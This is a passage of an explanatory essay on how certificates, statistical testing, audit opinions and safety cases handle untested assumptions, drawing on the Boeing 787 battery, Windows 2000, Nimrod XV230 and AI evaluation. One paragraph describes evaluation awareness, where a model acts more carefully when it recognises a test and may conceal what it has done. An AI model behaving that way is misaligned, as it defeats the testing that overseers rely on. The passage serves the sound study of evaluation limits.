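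Boeing's assessment did not explicitly discuss the assumption that a short circuit would stay within one cell, so reviewers had no written justification to challenge. It also did not consider what would happen if the assumption was wrong. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA missed the problem, and the FAA did not require a thermal runaway test. The FAA had also classed the battery as a redundant system, not a critical component, so its automated process for choosing which suppliers to examine did not select GS Yuasa. As with MCAS, a reassuring classification reduced the scrutiny that might have shown the classification was wrong.

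### Windows 2000

Microsoft's certificate for the Windows 2000 operating system came with a published list of assumptions, whereas Boeing left its battery assumption unstated. Microsoft obtained the certificate in October 2002 under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security. A protection profile sets out security requirements, and an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7 expresses how much confidence the evaluation gives that the product meets them. Windows 2000 received EAL4. Microsoft (2002) presented the certificate as evidence of its commitment to "deliver more secure systems". According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), the company "heavily touted" it.

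The requirements came mainly from the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The profile is meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection from accidental or casual breaches, and it expressly excludes determined attempts by hostile, well-funded attackers. It assumes that authorised users act "in a cooperating manner in a benign environment" (A.COOP) and that administrators are not careless, wilfully negligent or hostile (A.NO_EVIL_ADM). It also assumes that any other computer the system communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules (A.PEER), which rules out ordinary use of the internet.

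In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warned bluntly, "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He added that users should not install software unless they completely trusted its developer. He pointed out that an EAL is meaningless without the requirements behind it. A program that very reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to a customer who needs a black screen.

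Shapiro also complained that an EAL4 evaluation consists largely of paperwork and need not examine the software at all, which seems too harsh a description of the Windows evaluation. NIAP's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002), from the US government partnership that ran the scheme, records that the evaluators ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations of Windows. They also wrote their own tests for areas they thought Microsoft had missed or covered inadequately. But his point about the requirements still holds, because they assume that users are cooperative, and testing Windows could not make that true.

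Even the official descriptions of those users are hard to reconcile. The NIAP report refers to "a relatively benign environment" but warns that users may be untrustworthy and may try to get around the security controls. Perhaps both documents are meant for an office where a curious employee might snoop but nobody mounts a serious attack. The profile also states that it is suitable for a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called that word very unfortunate and blamed a tendency towards grade inflation among the people behind the Common Criteria.

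Microsoft had some excuse for choosing this profile. Shapiro conceded that it was the most complete one then standardised for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-like systems were no better in this respect, though harder to penetrate. The assumptions were also public, so a careful buyer could check them against the intended use, but many people apparently did not read that closely. Even *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blog post written to correct Shapiro, notes that people often overstate what an EAL shows about a product's security.

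### Why reviewers miss assumptions

Assumptions about users often come directly from the rules. Boeing could cite FAA guidance for its assumptions about pilots, and reviewers had seen the same wording for other aircraft models. Human behaviour is also harder to test than a wire or a battery. If people do respond badly, others may blame user error rather than the assumption.

Testers choose typical surroundings for sensible reasons. GS Yuasa's nail test used the temperature of a normal flight, although a battery must also survive abnormal flights. A test report lists what the laboratory measured, and a missing ground connection can easily go unnoticed among the details of the set-up. The real surroundings are often controlled by someone else, such as an office manager who connects Windows to the internet or the owner of the closed caravan where the Model H heater runs.

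The assumption that a new design will behave like an earlier one can be mistaken for evidence because it comes with real data. For the Boeing 787 battery, that data included 14,000 industrial cells that had not failed. Boeing also gave the battery the same maximum operating temperature, 70°C, as the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. Tests after the fire showed that the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at about 62°C. A reviewer who saw a familiar limit had little reason to ask whether it suited the new chemistry.

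Assuming that two systems are similar can also become a problem after certification. The evaluators tested Windows 2000 with its third service pack and one additional fix. The sec-certs database entry *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* lists the certificate as valid until September 2012. Anyone who relied on the certificate for a machine with later updates assumed that the updated system resembled the tested one.

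**Independence of failures.** Engineers usually analyse a system part by part, so they can miss how one failure affects another. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. If whatever breaks one always breaks the other, they fail together once in 1,000, and testing each safeguard alone would not reveal the difference. At Boston the shared cause was heat passing between cells. On the 737 MAX the pilots were the safeguard against MCAS, and the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off alerts that made the problem harder to diagnose. Boeing studied the pilots' response "regardless of underlying cause", so its simulation left out this connection.

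### When to rely on a declared assumption

Certification cannot work without some untested assumptions. Under SAE ARP 4754, an aviation industry guideline that the NTSB cites in its battery report, engineers should state each assumption explicitly, share it with the people who need to know about it, and justify it with data. The NTSB adds that the more harm a wrong assumption could cause, the more rigorously it should be checked. By that standard, one nail test was very weak evidence for ruling out a battery fire on an airliner.

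Relying on a declared assumption is sound if somebody can make it true and has agreed to do so. The Windows profile assumes that the computers are in a building with controlled access, and it makes the owner responsible for protecting them from physical attack, which an owner can do by measures such as locking the door. A company running Windows 2000 on a closed network, with trained administrators and staff it had reason to trust, could reasonably have relied on the certificate. It would not have been reasonable for a family with a modem to rely on it, and they probably never saw the profile.

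Nobody could guarantee that every 737 crew would recognise an MCAS failure promptly amid several other alerts. An assumption like that needs a realistic test, or a design that limits the damage if it is false. Boeing's changes to the 787 battery were meant both to prevent another failure and to limit the damage from one. The company added insulation between the cells to stop a failure spreading, and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The FAA's special conditions had not required that extra protection.

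## How much can a limited number of tests show?

Even if GS Yuasa's 2006 nail test had perfectly reproduced the aircraft's conditions, it would still have been only one trial, and a dangerous battery would often pass one. Simple mathematics shows how much a run of successful tests can rule out.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and no use affects any other. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n trials and no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became implausible. By a common convention, "implausible" means a chance of less than 5%:

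> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut 3/n works well above about 30 trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without failure | Highest failure rate, at 95% confidence | Expected failures in 10 million uses, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

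A product that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail 10,000 times in 10 million uses, though most people would probably read the result as "it doesn't fail". The single nail test could not rule out a battery in which nine out of ten failures spread.

The bound is a ceiling, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the ceiling, results this good would occur less than one time in 20. This does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being below the ceiling. To claim that, the tester would also need an estimate, made before testing, of how likely the system was to be good.

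One failure in the 3,000 trials raises the ceiling on the failure rate to about 0.16%. The developer will usually fix the fault and may want to count the other 2,999 trials as evidence for the repaired program. However, those trials tested the old version, and a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the only apparent way to become confident that the fix has not done so is to run the repaired program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

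### Failure rates of one in a billion

The limit that applied to the 787 battery, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system failing at that rate would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

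Testing cannot confirm that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take, on average, to see a single failure in such a system. Testing one copy would take 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. An estimate based on only one failure would also be very unreliable.

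Butler and Finelli also considered whether a tester could use the trend in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. By then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

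Faster testing helps in some cases. If a program receives one input a day in real use, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. Flight-control software gains nothing at that speed, because it already receives ten or more inputs a second. Chatbot testing can be sped up by running prompts on many machines at once. But the tester also has to decide whether each answer was correct, which Butler and Finelli warned can take longer than producing it. Checking is likely to be a bigger problem when the answer is a page of chemistry.

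Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from a different direction. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with an observer's belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the program, the chance that it will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is:

> t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion of them, which takes about 114,000 years. A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. In one example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must essentially have believed at the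 start that the system would achieve them.

Such a belief needs its own evidence. A manufacturer might point out that its development method has always worked. If the method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one alone, though not enough to reach one in a billion.

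Engineers can estimate very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Boeing estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. Suppose engineers had driven a nail into a cell in each of about 300 batteries, under realistic conditions, and the failure had never spread to other cells. That would have shown that at most 1% of cell failures spread. If Boeing's estimate had been right, failures would then have spread at most about once in a billion flight hours. Testing 300 batteries is feasible for an airliner. But the result depends on both figures being right, and Boeing's estimate turned out to be badly wrong.

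Some authorities have declined to use very low failure probabilities for software. The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Under British nuclear guidance of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to add separate protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

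### Self-driving cars

In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used the zero-failure bound to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by the 2013 rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

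This is the easiest version of the question because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Estimating the cars' true death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers. The human death rate has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

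Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Waymo (2026) reported that month that they were driving more than 4 million more each week. But Clubic says the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Waymo therefore combines deaths with serious injuries. It reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. This is impressive evidence about serious crashes in general, but applying it to deaths requires assuming that they follow the same pattern. The miles also come from pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), whereas RAND's benchmark covers every road in the country.

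Averages can also hide local differences. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over 50 million miles, but 4% more often in Austin.

### Adding coverage

The zero-failure bound applies only to the kinds of use that the tests represent. Suppose they represent a share c of real use, and the tester has established a ceiling b on the failure rate there. Nobody has tested the remaining share, 1 − c, so in the worst case the system fails there every time:

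> Overall failure rate ≤ c × b + (1 − c)

With c = 98% and b = 0.1%, the overall ceiling is 0.098% + 2%, or about 2.1%. The number of failures permitted in 10 million uses rises from 10,000 to about 210,000, and nearly all of them could come from the 2% of use that the tests left out.

| Change to the testing | Share covered | Ceiling inside | Overall ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 3,000 clean trials | 98% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
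| Ten times as many trials of the same kind | 98% | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| Tests extended to half of the missing uses | 99% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Even an infinite number of further trials inside the covered part would leave the ceiling at 2%.

Sensible products rarely fail every time they encounter something new, and a tester with some evidence about the untested part can replace the worst case with a better figure. If the failure rate there stays below 1%, the overall ceiling drops to about 0.12%. But that 1% needs evidence behind it, not just the assumption that the untested part "will probably be similar", which is how GS Yuasa's industrial cells came to stand in for aircraft cells.

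The share c is itself an estimate, because a developer rarely knows exactly how people will use a new product. It is also based only on how often each kind of use occurs, not on how much damage a failure would do. A condition that makes up a thousandth of use could still account for most of the deaths.

### Adding an assumption

The same reasoning applies to an assumption, which the formula calls A:

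> P(harm) ≤ P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(not A)

An engineer estimates the chance that an assumption holds and, to be conservative, treats the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. Littlewood and Strigini describe this approach and credit the underlying idea of "assumption coverage" to a 1991 report by D. Powell.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm over its lifetime if an assumption behind its certificate is true, and the assessor is 99% sure of that assumption. The overall chance of harm could then be slightly above 1%, about 10,000 times the figure the assessor might have printed on the certificate. With ten assumptions, each 99% certain, there can be up to a 10% chance that at least one is false.

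The two similar formulas describe different kinds of risk. With a gap in coverage, failures occur in a minority of uses. An assumption about a fixed fact is true or false for all uses at once. Boeing, for example, assumed that a short circuit in any 787 battery would stay within one cell. A 1% doubt about that assumption means a 1% chance that every plane in the fleet has the flaw.

P(A) is often just somebody's judgement. An engineer can test how a component fails, but can hardly calculate the probability that pilots will react within a few seconds to a fault they have never seen. A rough estimate is still useful for deciding where more work would help. In the example above, another million trials that take the assumption for granted would barely lower the ceiling, while a modest test of the assumption itself could lower it substantially.

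### When the formulas do not apply

The zero-failure bound holds only if the tests sample inputs in the same proportions as real use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the tester notices every failure.

Ordinary testing of an AI model can easily break the second requirement. Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful questions and words each in 30 ways, which makes 3,000 trials. If the model responds the same way to all 30 wordings of a question, the tester effectively has 100 trials, and the ceiling is 3% instead of 0.1%. Imperfect marking also raises the ceiling. If the person or program marking the answers catches only half of the failures, the 0.1% ceiling becomes 0.2%, and if none are caught, a perfect score sets no ceiling.

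Developers also update their models, connect them to new tools and change their safeguards. The earlier trials cannot show whether each change is harmless.

An attacker chooses inputs because they are likely to cause a failure, so tests based on ordinary use don't represent what an attacker will try. If the true failure rate is at the 0.1% ceiling, even an unskilled attacker who makes 3,000 random attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the ceiling is defined as the rate at which 3,000 trials have a 5% chance of producing no failures. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. Once they find a prompt that works, they can reuse it and share it, so the failures are not independent. A developer therefore can't use a failure rate measured on ordinary users to estimate how long a determined person would need to break the model.

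**Systems that behave differently under test.** Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine all the trials at once. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, the tester has measured only how often it fails when it is being careful. More tests of the same kind will lower the upper bound on that failure rate, but they won't show how often the model fails when it is less careful. In the second formula, A is the assumption that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and the tests provide no evidence for A if the model can recognise them. A tester could also miss failures if the model can conceal what it has done.

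### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that would state its limits in numbers. They complain that AI laws, including the EU's AI Act, require developers to show that risks are acceptable without defining "acceptable" or providing a way to measure it. They also distrust benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. They cite earlier work in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20% after small changes in formatting.

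In the first stage of Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs for which it must hold, ε. They regard choosing δ as a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, that engineers should not make on society's behalf. In the second stage, the developer tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. Anyone can repeat the test without seeing inside the model. A major update or a change in the system's use requires a new certificate.

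The calculation uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For an image classifier, RoMA works roughly as follows:

1. It takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, all within the limits set by ε.
2. It records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescales them if they do not.
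4. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a chosen confidence threshold.

gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of images in one category, such as "pedestrian detected", and averages the results. It then adds a margin for error from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average.

This would be a great improvement on a "certified safe" sticker. In the six-part certificate, ε specifies the conditions and δ the criterion. Levy and Perl also state that the certificate excludes deliberate attacks, inputs outside the tested range, fairness and explainability. They warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an authority could choose an ε that does not reflect the real hazards.

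The numbers are less convincing at the very low failure rates the paper targets. Its worked example is an automatic emergency braking system, with δ set at one failure in a billion operating hours. The paper calls this a proof of concept and acknowledges that a full validation would need a real deployed system. It also points out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin no larger than one in a billion, at 99% confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 billion billion images. Testing them at a million images a second would take some 73,000 years. The developer would also have to convert a failure rate per image into one per hour.

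The scheme is therefore subject to the limit that Butler and Finelli described in 1993. The limit still applies even though RoMA can calculate the chance of an event far rarer than any in its sample, because that calculation relies on the assumption that the bell curve keeps its shape where there are no data. Aviation is also a weaker precedent than Levy and Perl suggest. They cite its limit of one failure in a billion hours, but the version of the rule that Littlewood and Strigini cite excludes software faults from that figure.

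The method looks practical for more modest targets, since a margin of 1% needs only about 23,000 images. Language models are harder to test, because their scores often fail the bell-curve check when the tester introduces random typing errors. In one such experiment, RoMA's estimate was still only 0.17 percentage points from the true figure, which is close enough to check a limit of several per cent. But Levy and Perl concede that the result cannot support a formal certificate without the bell curve.

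### Forecasting rare behaviour

A tester who records only "pass" or "fail" loses information. In an electrical test of the Model H, a wire that nearly overheated would pass, but its temperature would be a warning. Similarly, language models usually generate answers partly at random, so the same question may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can estimate that probability learns much more than one who asks the question once and sees a refusal.

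*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting how risk grows as more people use a model. The method estimates how likely the model is to produce an unwanted behaviour in response to each test question, then applies extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The riskiest questions in a small sample indicate how risky the worst question in a much larger sample is likely to be.

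A simplified version of the calculation appears in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Let F be the share of questions whose chance of producing a harmful answer is no higher than some threshold:

> Chance that at least one of n questions exceeds the threshold = 1 − F^n

If 99.9% of questions are below the threshold, a set of 1,000 questions has a 63% chance of including at least one above it, and a set of 10,000 is almost certain to include one. To check the method, the researchers used 7,725 questions, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. They used 30% of the questions to predict the risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But both groups came from the same collection, so the test could not show how well the method would work on new kinds of questions.

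Forecasts for real deployments depend heavily on test questions resembling the ones users will later ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses the hope that this will hold for many risks, so that developers can build their tests from earlier usage or a small trial release. The sample must also contain enough high-risk questions to show how risk is distributed at the extreme. If the most dangerous questions are of a type missing from the sample, the forecast will leave them out, as the coverage formula would predict. The paper suggests that later work could check whether the sample captures the extreme and add estimates of uncertainty.

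Developers can also search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. This is closer to what an attacker does, but it rests on different assumptions, and the paper recommends weighing the two approaches against each other. The paper also proposes updating forecasts during deployment, when developers can see what people ask. These forecasts should be more accurate, but the model is already in use by then.

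## How do auditors and safety engineers sign off when evidence is missing?

Assessors have to write a conclusion even when testing is incomplete. Financial auditors have fixed rules for wording a conclusion when evidence is missing, and safety engineers have a method for setting out an argument so that its gaps stay visible. Both approaches are decades old, but auditors and engineers using them have still approved poorly supported conclusions.

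### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its financial statements as a whole are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions that could change a reader's decisions. Sometimes the auditor cannot get the evidence needed for that opinion. A fire may have destroyed the records, the company may have appointed the auditor too late to watch its staff count the stock, or managers may have refused to let the auditor watch. Auditors call this a scope limitation if no other procedure can supply the evidence.

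ISA 705 is the international standard that applies when auditors can't get enough evidence. According to IRBA's *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, the South African regulator's copy of the standard, the auditor must judge whether an undetected error could be material and whether its effects could also be pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, could make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts.

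| What the auditor has | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a company has 8% of its assets in a foreign business whose books the auditor cannot see. The auditor would probably qualify the opinion, writing that the accounts present the company's position fairly "except for the possible effects of" this matter. If the share were 80%, the auditor would have to disclaim, which means giving no opinion. The auditor would then write that it was engaged to audit the accounts, instead of writing that it had audited them.

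Several rules stop the auditor from softening the message. The heading must name the type of opinion, and the text below must explain why evidence is missing. Under the standard, the auditor may not write "subject to", because the phrase isn't clear or forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't add a clean opinion on one part, such as the cash balance, under the same accounting rules. In extremely rare cases, the auditor must disclaim an opinion despite having adequate evidence on each of several uncertainties, because nobody can tell how they might interact. A similar rule might have helped at Boeing, which analyzed its sensor and its pilots separately.

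If managers create the gap in evidence, the auditor must ask them to remove it, then take the matter to the board and look for other evidence. If the possible effects are still pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. The Irish version of the standard, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), still uses the same definition of "pervasive" and the same types of modified opinion.

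The words "as a whole" give the standard much of its force because they prevent a company from getting a clean opinion on its full accounts by leaving out the warehouse. Arconic, by contrast, narrowed the assessment of its cladding by rewording the contract.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants also check things other than accounts, such as a company's emissions or injury figures. The international standard for this work, ISAE 3000, allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the injury figures are correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention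 that causes us to believe that the figures are materially wrong."

The second sentence means more when the practitioner has looked harder. Ten trials without a failure would justify it just as 3,000 would, but they would rule out much less. ISAE 3000 therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work and state that it was less extensive than in a reasonable-assurance engagement. Brundage and colleagues' proposed levels for AI audits follow a similar idea.

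Limited assurance differs from a scope limitation, though the two are easy to confuse. In a limited-assurance engagement, the client and the practitioner agree at the start that the practitioner will do less work than in a full audit. If the practitioner completes that work and finds nothing wrong, the conclusion is unmodified, even though it may rest on less evidence than a qualified opinion from a full audit.

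### What a SOC 2 report carves out

In a SOC 2 report, an American accountant assesses a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, availability, confidentiality and a few other matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

Suppose a payroll company keeps its customers' records with a cloud host. The company can include the host's controls in its audit report or carve them out. If the company carves them out, the report describes what the host does and lists the controls the company assumes the host has, but the auditor doesn't test them. The report also lists controls that each customer must operate, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. The auditor's opinion assumes that the host and the customers operate these controls.

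None of this makes the opinion qualified, because the host's controls are outside the scope and the auditor has all the evidence the engagement called for. This division of labour is sensible if the host has its own SOC 2 report and somebody reads both reports. But the host may also have carved out a supplier, and the two reports may cover different periods. A customer who files the payroll report without reading it may also leave former employees' accounts open, unaware that closing them was a condition of the opinion.

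Under ISA 705, the heading of the auditor's opinion shows when evidence is missing within the audit's scope. A carve-out removes part of the system from the scope, so the heading doesn't change. The report discloses the exclusion, but the customer has to look for it.

### How a safety case records its gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Its author starts with a claim about the whole system and keeps dividing it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, works through an example for a military aircraft.

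The top claim is that the aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. Before arguing for it, the author has to define the context: the aircraft and its equipment, what "acceptably safe" means, the operation and the environment. The manual calls a claim of safety for every use in every environment "simply unrealistic". If commanders later want to fly the aircraft somewhere new, the defined context lets them see that the old argument doesn't cover it.

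One of the smaller claims is that flying orders mitigate the hazards. This is true only if somebody has identified all the credible hazards, so the example labels that condition an assumption and requires a justification for it elsewhere in the safety case. The example also marks the branches it does not develop, so readers can tell them from finished ones, which they cannot do with a sticker on a heater.

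The manual also shows how to change a claim that evidence can't support. Its example claim is that all aircrew are either qualified or learning from a qualified instructor. The simpler claim that all aircrew are qualified would be false, because training units fly with trainees.

### A worked example with a defeater

Suppose the maker of the invented Model H heater adds a sensor that shuts off the gas when carbon monoxide builds up. The maker now wants to argue that people can use the heater in a closed room.

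| Part of the safety case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For ten years, the heater will shut off before carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level |
| Context | A closed room of at least 20 cubic metres, less than 1,000 metres above sea level |
| Evidence 1 | Ten new heaters, run in such a room, all shut off in time |
| Evidence 2 | In bench tests, 300 new sensors all triggered the shut-off |
| Open assumption | An old sensor works as well as a new one |

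The room tests support the claim that the shut-off comes soon enough when the sensor works. The bench tests show with 95% confidence that new sensors fail at most about 1% of the time, if the 300 tested are representative. Neither set of tests included a sensor that had been in a dusty caravan for five winters.

In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the author would record "dust may block the sensor" as a defeater, a reason the argument may fail, and would then have to address it. The company could age 300 sensors in dusty air and test them again. If they all worked, that would be strong evidence against the defeater. If some failed, the company would have to improve the sensor, require owners to replace it, or claim less. The author may accept a remaining doubt, but must state it and explain why the risk is tolerable.

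Looking for defeaters is meant to counter the habit of collecting only favourable evidence. A safety case with no recorded defeaters may be very strong, or its author may not have looked for any, so it helps to have somebody else propose some.

An auditor applying ISA 705's test to the Model H would probably disclaim an opinion, since the missing evidence affects most of the ten years. If the only gap were the heater's performance in large rooms with high ceilings, a qualified ("except for") opinion might be enough. Safety cases usually have no such rule, so a manager can still sign one after its author has marked an assumption as open in the right place.

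### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The year before, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case that should have identified the danger.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the investigation that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the aerospace company responsible for the first two phases, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both.

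At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task properly. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The ministry's Nimrod project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

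The project team then assessed the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review's summary calls the rupture a missed "wake up call". The whole exercise took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). But the Haddon-Cave Review also blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because British Aerospace had permanently fitted the refuelling system in about 1989, and the first two decades of flying provided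 little evidence of that system's safety. The RAF had also been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s.

The hazard list correctly labelled H73 "Open", but that information didn't reach the meeting. A rule like ISA 705's would have helped, because with 40% of the hazards open, the only defensible heading would have been a disclaimer. To hide the open hazards, BAE Systems would have had to misstate the result instead of just leaving out the number. The rule still wouldn't have protected against an adviser who signed without reading.

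The problem was not new. Haddon-Cave cites the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to focus on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. He also repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about diagrams with a box stating that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated". The box refers the reader to a hazard log, which may not fully support that claim.

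Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to help write them, and he wanted a new name, "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected the new name.

### Do readers notice the caveats?

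Accounting researchers use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors verify and what readers believe they verified. Brenda Porter surveyed auditors and the public in New Zealand and, in a study published in 1993, attributed about half of the gap to standards that did not require work the public could reasonably expect. Another 34% came from unreasonable expectations, and 16% from auditors who seemed to fall short of their existing duties. Better explanations might reduce the unreasonable expectations, but they can't make up for audit work that wasn't done.

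Explanations can also backfire. In 1991 David Hatherly, John Innes and Tom Brown tested a longer audit report that explained what auditors do. It corrected some misconceptions among readers but made them more positive about matters the added text didn't address. In focus groups for a 2011 study, Glen Gray and colleagues found that users often looked only at whether the opinion was clean and which firm had signed it.

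There is good reason to think caveats go unread. The British Board of Agrément warned about untested colours, but Arconic still used the certificate to sell them. A careful caveat deep in a report may protect the assessor in court more than it protects anyone else.

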